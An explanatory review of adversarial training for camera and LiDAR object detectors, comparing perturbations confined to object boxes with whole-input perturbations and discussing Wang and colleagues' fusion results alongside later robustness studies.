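# Adversarial training of object detectors on object regions or on the whole input

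## What does it mean to confine an adversarial perturbation to an object's box?

Object detection means finding and naming the objects in an image or a laser scan. A self-driving car uses it to locate other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The models that do this are neural networks, and as with other neural networks, someone who knows a model's internals can compute a change to its input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the output badly wrong. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, which adds these altered inputs to the training data so that the network learns to give the right answer on them too.

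Adversarial training can alter a detector's whole input image or only the rectangular boxes around the objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried both in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, using detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. They found that altering the whole input often made a detector worse than one trained without adversarial examples. To understand why this is strange, readers need to know how detectors work, how researchers score them and what an attacker is allowed to do.

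### What a detector produces, and how to score it

A detector receives a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as three million numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. It returns a list in which each entry has four numbers that define a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and labels directly, as does a newer family that began with DETR and uses transformers.

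During training, a loss function measures how wrong the detector's output is. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split the typical loss into terms for predicting the wrong class, misjudging whether the box holds any object, and misplacing the box. An attacker can try to increase any of these terms, and Wang and colleagues try to increase the one for misplacing the box.

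Evaluators score a prediction by comparing it with a box that a human annotator drew. They compute intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose a car's true box is 250 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, 50 pixels too far to the right, has an IoU of 20,000/30,000, or 0.67. A box that encloses the car with a margin of 25 pixels on every side has an IoU of 0.56. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU exceeds a threshold. Both predicted boxes pass at the older threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.7, which Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) set for vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Wang and colleagues' main results use this driving dataset. If a prediction has the right class and exceeds the threshold for several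 true boxes, *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) matches it to the one with the highest IoU.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With four cars in view and five predicted boxes, three of them correct, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision, so one pair of numbers does not fully describe a detector. Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) defines mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all object classes. The COCO benchmark, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

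Papers use the term "mAP" inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for the average over thresholds, and some papers report it from 0 to 1 while others report it from 0 to 100. An mAP of 0.36 on Waymo can't be compared directly with one of 42 on COCO. Scores are worth comparing only between models tested on the same data under the same scoring rule.

### Perturbations, and training against them

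An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small numbers added to the input x. Its budget ε limits how much each value can change, but not how many values change. With ε = 2, a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 198 to 202. This limit is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of δ, which is its largest absolute entry.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why that omission matters so much. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With three million values, shifts too small to see can therefore change the sum by a large amount.

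The same reasoning gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes how the loss L would respond to a small change in each input value, keeps only the sign of each answer, and moves every value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the right answer and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input. On handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, though people can still read digits altered that much.

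Real networks are not linear, so one long step can miss better perturbations nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps of size α. It usually starts from a random perturbation within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step, and clips any value that has strayed too far:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε)

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, ran ten such steps of 2/255 of the brightness range against a version of DETR, under a budget of 8/255. Its mAP on COCO fell from 42.1 to 0.97. The attack ignores the detection loss and disrupts the network's attention weights, which control how much each part of the image influences every other part. It targets these weights only at positions inside detected objects, but the perturbation may still cover the whole image. The part of the computation an attack targets and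 the pixels it may change are therefore separate choices, and box-only training restricts only the pixels.

Adversarial training turns these attacks into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its output. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so the attack must run again on each batch of training data. Doing this with PGD takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues train with FGSM from a random start and keep PGD for testing.

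Random noise cannot replace the inner maximisation in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error of 17.9% on FGSM images, while two control networks trained on random noise of the same size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if the inner loss is close to zero, no perturbation in S can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S.

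### The mask

Confining a perturbation to a box is a way of choosing S. A mask m is a grid of the same shape as the input, with 1 wherever the attacker may make changes and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by m, entry by entry, wipes out every change outside the permitted region. For a single sensor, Wang and colleagues' training objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ ⊙ m; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

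where f is the detector and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. In whole-input training m is 1 everywhere. In box-only training m is 1 inside the objects' boxes and 0 outside. The loss, the budget, the network and the data can all stay the same. (In Wang and colleagues' version only the boxes of cars count, although their detectors also look for pedestrians and cyclists.)

If the 1,000 by 1,000 image contains two cars, each with a box of 250 by 100 pixels, the boxes cover 50,000 pixels, or 5% of the image. With ε = 2, the box mask lets the attacker change 150,000 of the three million values, each by at most 2. The attacker can slightly lighten or darken a car door, and also the bits of road in the corners of the box, because the car doesn't fill its box. The other 950,000 pixels stay unchanged. The whole-image mask lets the attacker change twenty times as many values, again by at most 2 each,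 including those in the sky, the shop fronts and the empty lane.

An attacker can make use of pixels outside the object's box. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs only the background and produces false detections. The background can also affect the detection of real objects. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) observe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that, in detectors such as YOLO, pixels outside a box may affect its label. In one of their examples, a faint perturbation of a whole image made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. When they perturbed only the sign, the detector still found an object there but labelled it a vase.

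Every box-only perturbation is also an allowed whole-image perturbation, one that is zero on the background. An attacker who can perturb the whole image is therefore at least as strong as one confined to the box, and a detector that withstood every whole-image perturbation would also withstand every box-only one. In theory, this makes whole-image training the cautious choice, which is why Wang and colleagues' finding is odd.

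Box-only training also leaves much more of the training data clean, because it never perturbs the background or any part of an image without cars.

Because the mask comes from the labels, it can also reveal the correct box to the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, raise this problem for training with adversarial patches, which are small areas of strong perturbation. If the patch is always in the same place relative to the box, the model may learn to find the box by finding the patch, so they place their patches at random within the box. A perturbation that stops exactly at the edge of the box seems to have the same problem.

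Perturbations can also be confined to boxes in LiDAR data. A LiDAR scanner records its surroundings as a point cloud, a set of points in space where its laser pulses bounced off something. Each object is labelled with a three-dimensional box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. Points have no colour to adjust, so the attacker moves them instead. Wang and colleagues' training allows shifts of up to 0.3 metres. A box mask limits the shifts to points inside the boxes, such as those on a car's door or bumper, whereas without a mask the attacker can also distort the road, kerbs and buildings.

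In KITTI, a German driving dataset, the share of the input inside the boxes is about as small as in the worked image. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Data Augmentation for LiDAR based 3D Object Detection*, counted an average of 19,047 points per training scene within the camera's view, of which 1,382, or about 7%, lay inside boxes.

LiDAR adds two complications. Its perturbations are measured in metres and the camera's in pixel values, so the two sensors can't be given equal budgets. Wang and colleagues also convert the point cloud into a depth image before it enters the network, filling each gap with the value of the nearest point. Moving a point therefore changes the surrounding pixels too, so the edge of the mask is probably blurrier for LiDAR than for the camera.

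### Digital and physically realisable attacks

Everything so far assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the numbers after the sensor has recorded them. A physically realisable attack has to work on a real object in front of a real sensor. Li and colleagues distinguish adversarial patches, such as a printed square, from adversarial textures, which cover most of an object's surface. A clothing pattern that hides the wearer from a person detector is one such texture. They regard perturbations of every pixel as physically unrealistic, and this seems right, since an attacker cannot alter the sky. A physical attacker can change only a smaller area but can use much stronger colours there. In Li and colleagues' formula for patch training, the mask is small and the budget can be as large as 1, the full range from black to white. Their formula therefore differs from whole-image training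 in both the mask and the budget, whereas Wang and colleagues hold the budget fixed.

Physical attacks need that strength because distance, viewing angle, lighting and printer ink all weaken a subtle pattern. Lu and colleagues designed three adversarial stop signs that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when inserted digitally into videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them on a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally, while the third, which had a much more extreme pattern, did better. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a 60-pixel digital patch caused a boat to be classified as a cat with a confidence of 0.92, while a 160-pixel physical patch caused a bicycle to be classified as a motorbike with a confidence of only 0.36. The objects differ, so these examples illustrate the gap between digital and physical attacks but don't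 measure it.

Wang and colleagues call a box-only perturbation with ε = 2 physically realisable, though at one point they describe it only as closer to such attacks. The second description is more accurate. The perturbation is a digital attack in roughly the place where a physical one would be, but a change of two brightness steps would hardly survive being printed and photographed, and the road in the corners of the box is not part of the car.

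A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see the network's internals, so they must either work from its outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute model, in which case it may not work on the original network.

### What "generalise" can mean

The claim that one kind of training "generalises better" can mean at least six things. Suppose a camera-and-LiDAR detector has been adversarially trained with whole-image perturbations at ε = 2.

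| Kind of test | Example for this detector |
|---|---|
| Clean test data | New street scenes with no attack |
| The same attack on new data | Whole-image PGD at ε = 2 on those new scenes |
| A different mask or budget | Changes inside car boxes only, or ε = 5 |
| A physical attack | A printed patch on a car door |
| An attack on another sensor | LiDAR points move while the camera image stays clean |
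| A natural shift | Fog, or a city that was not in the training data |

The min-max objective trains only for the case in the second row, and even there the test scenes are new. Good results in that row are weak evidence about the others, since adversarial training often does poorly against threats it did not include, as Li and colleagues note. Natural shifts are even further from what the objective trains for, because they involve no adversary. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats robustness to these shifts as a separate kind, and gives changes of background or visual style as examples. Natural shifts can still be severe. Sun and colleagues found a pronounced gap between the cities in the Waymo data, and fog can show up in a LiDAR scan as an object that is not there.

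"Generalise" can also describe the attack. Lu and colleagues say a perturbation generalises if it still fools the detector from another distance or against another background, which is bad for the defender. In the sections that follow, "generalise" always refers to the detector, and the six kinds of test are kept separate.

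## What did the direct comparison on camera and LiDAR detectors find?

Wang and colleagues ran four of those six kinds of test: clean data, the attack a detector had trained on, a different mask or budget, and an attack on the other sensor. They did not test physical attacks or natural shifts. The work dates from 2020, was revised in 2021, and uses detectors from that time.

Whole-image training reduced the best detector's clean score by almost half and left it weaker against most camera attacks than it was with no defence. Box-only training did less harm, but it rarely made a detector much more robust than the undefended one.

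### Four detectors and six kinds of adversarial training

The study uses four versions of YOLOv4, a one-stage detector. The camera-only version receives the three colour channels of an image. The depth-only version receives two channels computed from the laser scan, which give the depth at each pixel and the distance from that pixel to the laser point that supplied its depth. The early-fusion version stacks all five channels into one input for an ordinary YOLOv4. The late-fusion version has a separate feature extractor for each sensor and joins the two sets of features just before it predicts boxes.

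All four models predict flat rectangles in the image, which makes it fair to compare the camera-only model with the others. They also start from random weights, because Wang and colleagues worried that the weights detectors often start from, which are pretrained on photographs, would bias a fusion model towards the camera.

They trained on a tenth of the Waymo frames, using only the front camera. They tested on the first frame of each of the 202 validation sequences. Frames from one sequence look much alike, so using more of them would have added little.

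The comparison covered six kinds of adversarial training, which perturbed the camera image (ε = 2), the point cloud (shifts of up to 0.3 metres) or both together, either everywhere or only inside car boxes. Each ran for 25 passes through the data, compared with 300 for ordinary training. A much longer run with a conventional learning-rate schedule gave no extra robustness. The test attacks perturbed one sensor at a time, either everywhere or only inside the boxes, over a range of budgets.

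Robustness here means a detector's mAP under attack, not the share of its clean mAP that it keeps. A detector that scores 0.200 on clean data can hardly score above 0.200 under attack, even if the attack barely affects it. An undefended detector that starts at 0.361 can lose a lot of mAP and still look more robust.

### Attacks on the camera

Before any adversarial training, the detectors that used two sensors were more accurate on clean Waymo data than those that used one. Early fusion reached an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, against 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for depth alone. Early fusion was also far more robust to whole-image attacks than the camera-only model, and clearly more robust than late fusion. Against the other attacks, early and late fusion performed almost equally.

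Whole-image training cut the clean score of early fusion from 0.361 to 0.200. Under attack, including the whole-image attacks it had trained on, the trained model scored lower than the undefended one until the attack budget became very large, and at that point every model did badly.

Whole-image training was barely better than box-only training against whole-image attacks, and much worse against attacks confined to car boxes. The second result is hard to explain, since whole-image training should have covered box-only attacks as well.

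Wang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a street scene and a late-fusion detector. After whole-image training, the detector still finds a car in the clean image but draws a box far too large for it. They call this safe, because the box contains the car, but useless for judging where the car ends. They also call it a form of overfitting, which may not be the right word. Oversized boxes lower IoU scores, so if whole-image training mainly inflates boxes, much of the lost mAP could come from cars the detector found but boxed too loosely, though Wang and colleagues don't report how much.

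Several of their results fit the headline less well:

- Box-only training brought little improvement over the undefended model against either kind of camera attack. Its advantage is over whole-image training.
- Whole-image training did make late fusion more robust to whole-image attacks, though not to box attacks.
- The camera-only detector became more robust to whole-image attacks at budgets up to about ε = 5, and its clean score suffered no more than those of the fusion models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to sensor fusion, which studies of other camera-only detectors can test.
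- Whole-image training helped against black-box attacks. Here the attacker computes a perturbation on the camera-only model and applies it to the early-fusion model.

Some of the black-box improvement may come from perturbations that transfer less well. In the "after" condition, both the model that supplied the perturbation and the model that received it had undergone whole-image training, so the attack changed as well as the defence. Wang and colleagues also tried training the early-fusion model on perturbations taken from the camera-only model, but this ruined its clean performance, and they left the idea for future work.

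Adversarial training also removed most of the benefit of a second sensor. After this training, the fusion models were hardly more robust to box attacks than the camera-only model.

### Attacks on the LiDAR

Moving laser points gave a milder version of the same pattern. The clean scores on Waymo were:

| Detector | Undefended | Trained on the whole point cloud | Trained on car boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
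| Early fusion | 0.361 | 0.301 | 0.338 |
| Late fusion | 0.350 | 0.295 | 0.331 |

Training on the whole point cloud lowered the clean score by about a sixth, and training on boxes lowered it by about a twentieth. With either mask, the trained detectors were clearly more robust than undefended early fusion when the attacker could move every point. So adversarial training against LiDAR attacks did make detectors more robust to those attacks, while training against camera attacks mostly did not, and the choice of mask mattered less.

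Attacks on the points inside car boxes reversed the ranking, with the undefended model more robust than every adversarially trained one. Training on the whole point cloud reduced robustness the most, so box-only training was again the better of the two defences.

Two features of the set-up probably favour the undefended model here. Converting the point cloud into a depth image smooths out some of the shifts, as Wang and colleagues point out, which weakens the attack before it reaches the network. The attack also moves only points inside car boxes, so even if it hid every car, the scores for pedestrians and cyclists, which make up two thirds of the mAP, could stay nearly intact. When the attack lowers the mAP so little, the drop in clean score from adversarial training outweighs any robustness gained.

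### Harm to the other sensor

Training a fusion detector against attacks on one sensor may make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Wang and colleagues call these effects cross-channel externalities and found them in both directions.

Detectors trained against attacks on the whole camera image did worst when the LiDAR was attacked. Their performance fell dramatically whether the attacker moved every point or only those in car boxes, and late fusion generally lost more performance than early fusion. Box-only training on the camera did less damage, but it also left detectors weaker against LiDAR attacks than undefended ones. Training against LiDAR attacks usually made detectors somewhat weaker against camera attacks. The exception was late fusion with box-only LiDAR training, which was almost exactly as robust to camera attacks as the undefended model.

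Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse a linear model that suggests where such harm could come from. Suppose the right answer is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where only the camera sees z₁, only the LiDAR sees z₂, and both see z₃. For a car, z₁ might be its colour, z₂ its distance, and z₃ the fact that there is an object there at all. The detector needs a total weight of β₃ on the shared information, but can split it into g₁ for the camera's copy and g₂ for the LiDAR's. On clean data every split with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ is perfect, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer one over another.

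The split matters as soon as someone attacks. With a budget of ε, the largest shift that an attacker can cause is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the attacked sensor. This comes to ε(|β₁| + |g₁|) for the camera and ε(|β₂| + |g₂|) for the LiDAR. Take β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3:

| Split of the shared weight | Damage from a camera attack | Damage from a LiDAR attack |
|---|---|---|
| All on the LiDAR (g₁ = 0, g₂ = 3) | 1ε | 5ε |
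| Even (g₁ = 1.5, g₂ = 1.5) | 2.5ε | 3.5ε |
| Best worst case (g₁ = 2, g₂ = 1) | 3ε | 3ε |

Adversarial training on the camera alone moves the model towards the top row. It learns to take the shared information from LiDAR, which was not attacked in training, so a LiDAR attack does more damage than before. This would explain the harm to the other sensor, but it can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. The same model predicts that camera training makes camera attacks less damaging and leaves the clean score unchanged, and neither happened with early fusion on Waymo.

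Some of the measured harm also comes from the lower clean score. An early-fusion model that has fallen to 0.200 on clean data will do badly under a LiDAR attack even if it doesn't rely on LiDAR any more than before. The published curves combine the effect of the lower clean score with that of any greater reliance on LiDAR. Separating the two would require comparing how far each model falls from its own clean score.

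### Training on both sensors at once

Training on both sensors is the obvious remedy if training on one leaves the other vulnerable. Wang and colleagues did this by perturbing the image and the point cloud together, then attacked one sensor at a time as before.

The results improved slightly. Early fusion with joint training was now more robust than the undefended model to attacks on the whole image and to attacks on the whole point cloud. Late fusion was still less robust than its undefended version to both kinds of camera attack. Every jointly trained model was more robust than its undefended version when the attacker could move all the laser points, but less robust when the attacker could move only those in car boxes.

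Joint training also produced the strongest evidence in the study for confining the perturbation to objects. Detectors trained on car boxes in both sensors almost always beat those trained on the whole of both inputs, even against whole-image and whole-cloud attacks. In the single-sensor experiments, by contrast, whole-image training kept a slight lead against whole-image attacks.

Kim and Ghosh's linear model gives only qualified support to perturbing both sensors at once. The combined damage in the example is ε(1 + 2 + |g₁| + |g₂|), which equals 6ε for all three splits in the table. Kim and Ghosh conclude that, as long as neither sensor's private information dominates, joint adversarial training can protect against single-sensor attacks as well as a method designed for them. The best split is indeed one of joint training's solutions, but the objective has the same value for the worst split,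 so it doesn't favor the best one.

The model gives a definite answer for random noise. The expected squared error from noise on one sensor grows with the *squares* of its weights, and noise on both sensors at once leads to the even split. In the example, the even split gives errors of 3.25 for the camera and 6.25 for the LiDAR, in units of the noise variance. Putting 2 on the camera and 1 on the LiDAR gives an error of 5 for each, which lowers the worst-case error from 6.25 to 5.

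This led Kim and Ghosh to a different training method. At every other step it adds noise to one sensor at a time, computes the loss for each, and updates the network on whichever loss is larger. The remaining steps use clean data. They tested it on AVOD, a two-stage detector that combines a camera with a bird's-eye view of the laser scan. They used heavy random noise, with standard deviations of about 190 brightness steps for the camera and 15 centimetres for the LiDAR. The figures below are average precision for 3D car detection on KITTI at moderate difficulty, in a version of AVOD that averages the two sensors' features:

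| Training | Clean | Noise on the sensor that hurts more |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise on one sensor at a time, larger loss | 67.1 | 62.1 |

For this version of AVOD, training on each sensor separately beat training on both at once by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing that joint training gives robustness to single-sensor attacks, but this result is closer to the opposite. The ranking partly reversed when Kim and Ghosh replaced the averaging with a layer that learns how to mix the two sensors' features. Training with noise on both sensors at once then did better on the easy cars and slightly worse on the moderate ones.

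Wang and colleagues trained detectors against camera attacks only, LiDAR attacks only, or both at once. They did not train one detector against camera attacks at some steps and LiDAR attacks at others, which is the approach that the random-noise results favour.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, did try it with adversarial perturbations. Their KITTI detector has three inputs: a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Their attacks have no box mask and allow 16 brightness steps, eight times the budget in Wang and colleagues' camera training. They compared three ways of combining the sensors, all trained on attacks against one input at a time. The average precision for cars at moderate difficulty was:

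| Method | Clean | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's mixing layer | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gating | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

With Kim and Ghosh's layer, whole-input adversarial training lowered the clean score by 22 points. Under a camera attack, the trained detector did worse than the undefended one on cars and slightly better on pedestrians and cyclists. This is a second example of the failure that Wang and colleagues describe, from a different group and with a different detector.

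The detectors in the next two rows also trained on perturbations of whole inputs, and they became far more robust with only a small loss of performance on clean data. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the mask. Gating multiplies each sensor's features by a learned factor before combining them. The odd-one-out method adds a small network that predicts which input, if any, disagrees with the others, and then gives most weight to a combination that leaves that input out. It identified the attacked input more than 93% of the time. It keeps the feature extractors as they were after clean training and trains only about 3% of the network's weights on perturbed data.

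Whole-input training can therefore work in a fusion detector that has a way to discount a sensor. Wang and colleagues' detectors have no component designed for this, since early fusion stacks the channels and late fusion joins the features end to end. Yang and colleagues didn't test box-only training, so it is unknown whether the mask would still matter in a detector with gating. Their method also depends on having three inputs. If two inputs agree and the third doesn't, the one that differs is easy to identify, but a disagreement between a camera and a LiDAR doesn't show which is wrong.

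### KITTI and AVOD

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on KITTI, attacking 118 randomly chosen validation scenes. They also ran part of them on AVOD. These are the clean scores:

| Detector | Undefended | Camera, whole | Camera, boxes | LiDAR, whole | LiDAR, boxes | Both, whole | Both, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – | – | – |
| Depth only | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 | – | – |
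| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD (cars only) | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Box-only training has a higher clean score than whole-input training in all eleven pairs, by 0.014 to 0.046. This is the most consistent result in the study, and it probably isn't specific to one architecture, because it holds for a two-stage detector as well as YOLOv4. It is also the least surprising, since box-only training leaves most of every image and scan clean. No adversarially trained model matches the clean score of its undefended version.

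The size of the harm is less consistent. Whole-image training lowered early fusion's clean score by 45% on Waymo but only 14% on KITTI. Wang and colleagues say that the two datasets lead to mostly the same conclusions. That may be true of the direction of the effects, but the drop to 0.200 happened only once.

The KITTI results also weaken the claim that fusion causes the loss in clean score. On KITTI, whole-image training reduced the camera-only model's clean score by 22%, compared with 14% for early fusion and 10% for late fusion.

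The KITTI results aren't a fully independent check, either, because the YOLOv4 models started their KITTI training from weights learned on Waymo. Any peculiarities of those weights could have carried over.

On KITTI, early fusion was extremely robust to attacks on the LiDAR, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because it made little use of the LiDAR. A robust score can be misleading because a detector that ignored a sensor altogether would be perfectly robust to attacks on it, but would gain nothing from having it.

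AVOD behaved differently from YOLOv4. It was so vulnerable to LiDAR attacks that Wang and colleagues halved the training budget to 0.15 metres. They think the bird's-eye view is responsible, because it preserves every shifted point, whereas the depth image blurs them. Training AVOD against attacks on one sensor made it slightly more robust to those attacks and less robust to attacks on the other sensor. Joint training kept the gain against LiDAR attacks and made AVOD much more robust to camera attacks than LiDAR training alone did.

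Wang and colleagues conclude from KITTI that training on a sensor can make that sensor robust, but that protecting the whole detector takes joint training. Their conclusion from Waymo is harsher, as training on a single sensor there was "often detrimental even to robustness".

### How precise the results are

The clean scores in these tables are the only exact numbers in the comparison. Wang and colleagues publish the scores under attack only as curves. Descriptions such as "much less robust" therefore rest on the visible gap between two curves, and readers can't calculate the size of that gap at a given attack budget from the text.

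The curves have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues don't report training any model more than once, so the effect of a different random start is unknown. With only 202 test scenes on Waymo and 118 on KITTI, the choice of scenes could also matter, especially for cyclists, who count for a third of the mAP but are probably rare in so small a sample. The drop from 0.361 to 0.200 seems too large for these effects to explain. A single difference of 0.014 on KITTI could easily be chance, although eleven differences in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Kim and Ghosh give 95% intervals, mostly well under one point, but these come from testing the same trained model five times with fresh noise, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

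The comparison also changes both where the perturbation is applied and how much damage it can do, since perturbing the whole image can do more damage than perturbing the boxes at the same ε. Wang and colleagues didn't train on whole images with a smaller ε that would make the two attacks equally damaging. Their results could therefore mean that the background is a bad place to perturb, or only that ε = 2 over a whole image is too strong for these detectors to learn from.

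Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, raised another objection, to the first version of the paper. The attack in that version perturbs the camera and LiDAR inputs independently, so the changes in the image need not match the changes in the point cloud. No single real object would produce both, so the attack may be impossible to carry out. The objection applies equally to box-only and whole-input perturbations.

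### Fusion studies since then

No published study appears to have replicated the comparison between box-only and whole-input training on a fusion detector, though later studies are relevant to parts of it.

Tu and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence for training on a small region. They simulated an object on a car's roof, at most 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high, and optimised its shape and colours so that one object would work on any car. On XENITH, a dataset from North American cities, the object made the detector miss the car carrying it or detect a vehicle that wasn't there in 49.8% of cases. Adversarial training against the object cut this to 15.0%, while average precision on clean data fell by only about half a point from 84.6. They didn't compare this with whole-input training, and they trained and tested against the same kind of object, so the result shows only that localised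 training can work well on a fusion detector against the kind of attack it was trained on.

Their undefended detectors also contradict one of Wang and colleagues' main findings, that a fusion model is usually harder to attack than a single-sensor one. On XENITH, a LiDAR-only detector succumbed to an object of this kind in 32.6% of cases, and adding a camera raised the figure to 49.8%. On KITTI the two were almost equal. Other studies side with Tu and colleagues:

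- *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that a fusion model was as vulnerable as a single-sensor one.
- *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that a second sensor gave one 3D detector only limited protection.
- *Fusion Is Not Enough*, a conference paper from 2024, describes patches that attack only the camera and compromised all six of the camera-and-LiDAR models tested, in the worst case cutting mAP from 0.824 to 0.353.

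The studies may disagree partly because they use different attacks. Wang and colleagues spread small changes over an input, while Tu and colleagues insert a conspicuous object. Still, Wang and colleagues' optimistic view of undefended fusion now looks like the exception. This matters for the comparison of masks, because any finding that a trained detector is "worse than undefended" depends on how well the undefended one performed.

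By 2026 research had extended to radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two published models that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They degraded the camera image in eight ways, including several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and corrupted the radar data in three ways (wrong distances, missing points and invented points). These distortions are fixed rather than computed from the model's errors, so they are weaker tests than PGD at the same visible strength.

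Corrupting the camera images hurt performance far more than corrupting the radar data. For the object detector CRN, the strongest vertical motion blur lowered mAP from 0.473 to 0.354, or 25%. Radar distance errors of 200% lowered it from 0.575 to 0.530, or 8%, and removing 70% of the radar points lowered it to 0.559. The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so the percentages are safer to compare. Adding 10% of invented radar points raised the score slightly, to 0.582, which suggests that differences of a hundredth mean little. In depth estimation, the average error of one model rose about fivefold under the strongest vertical blur but only 13% with the worst radar distances.

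Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors combine their inputs. The camera usually proposes the objects, and the detector discards radar points that match none of them. The apparent robustness to radar attacks therefore probably has the same cause as early fusion's robustness to LiDAR attacks on KITTI, because in both cases the detector seems to depend mostly on its camera. Not every fusion model depends mostly on its camera. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack called DejaVu that delays the data without changing it. Delaying a LiDAR scan by one frame reduced the mAP of 3D detection by 88.5%.

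None of the five camera-and-radar models had adversarial training, and Zhou and colleagues don't compare masks. Their study does suggest that measurements on one fusion design may not carry over to another. If a detector relies heavily on one sensor, training it against attacks on that sensor is very different from training it against attacks on the other. As a remedy, they propose a detector that estimates how reliable each sensor is and shifts weight between them, much like Yang and colleagues' gating and odd-one-out methods, but they haven't built or tested it.

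In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found that recent LiDAR-only models were as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones. So the age of Wang and colleagues' detectors is a weaker reason to discount their results than the single training runs and the missing control for attack strength.

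## Why can training on a stronger attack leave a model weaker against a milder one?

Whole-image training left Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector weaker against attacks confined to car boxes than it was with no defence. This happened even though an attacker who may change every pixel can also make any change confined to the boxes. A stronger attack does at least as much damage as a milder one to any given model, but training on it produces a different model, which may have lost something that was useful against the milder attack.

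### What set inclusion guarantees

Write R_box(θ) for the average loss of a model with weights θ when the attacker does the worst possible thing inside the boxes, and R_whole(θ) for the same quantity when the attacker may use the whole input. For any single model,

R_box(θ) ≤ R_whole(θ)

because the maximum over a larger set of perturbations cannot be smaller. Now let θ_B be the result of box-only training and θ_W the result of whole-input training. Suppose that training is ideal, with unlimited data, an attack that always finds the worst perturbation and an optimiser that always finds the best weights. Then

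R_box(θ_B) ≤ R_box(θ_W) and R_whole(θ_W) ≤ R_whole(θ_B)

simply because each model minimises its own objective. Against box attacks, whole-input training can therefore at best tie with box-only training, so its inferiority there is no surprise.

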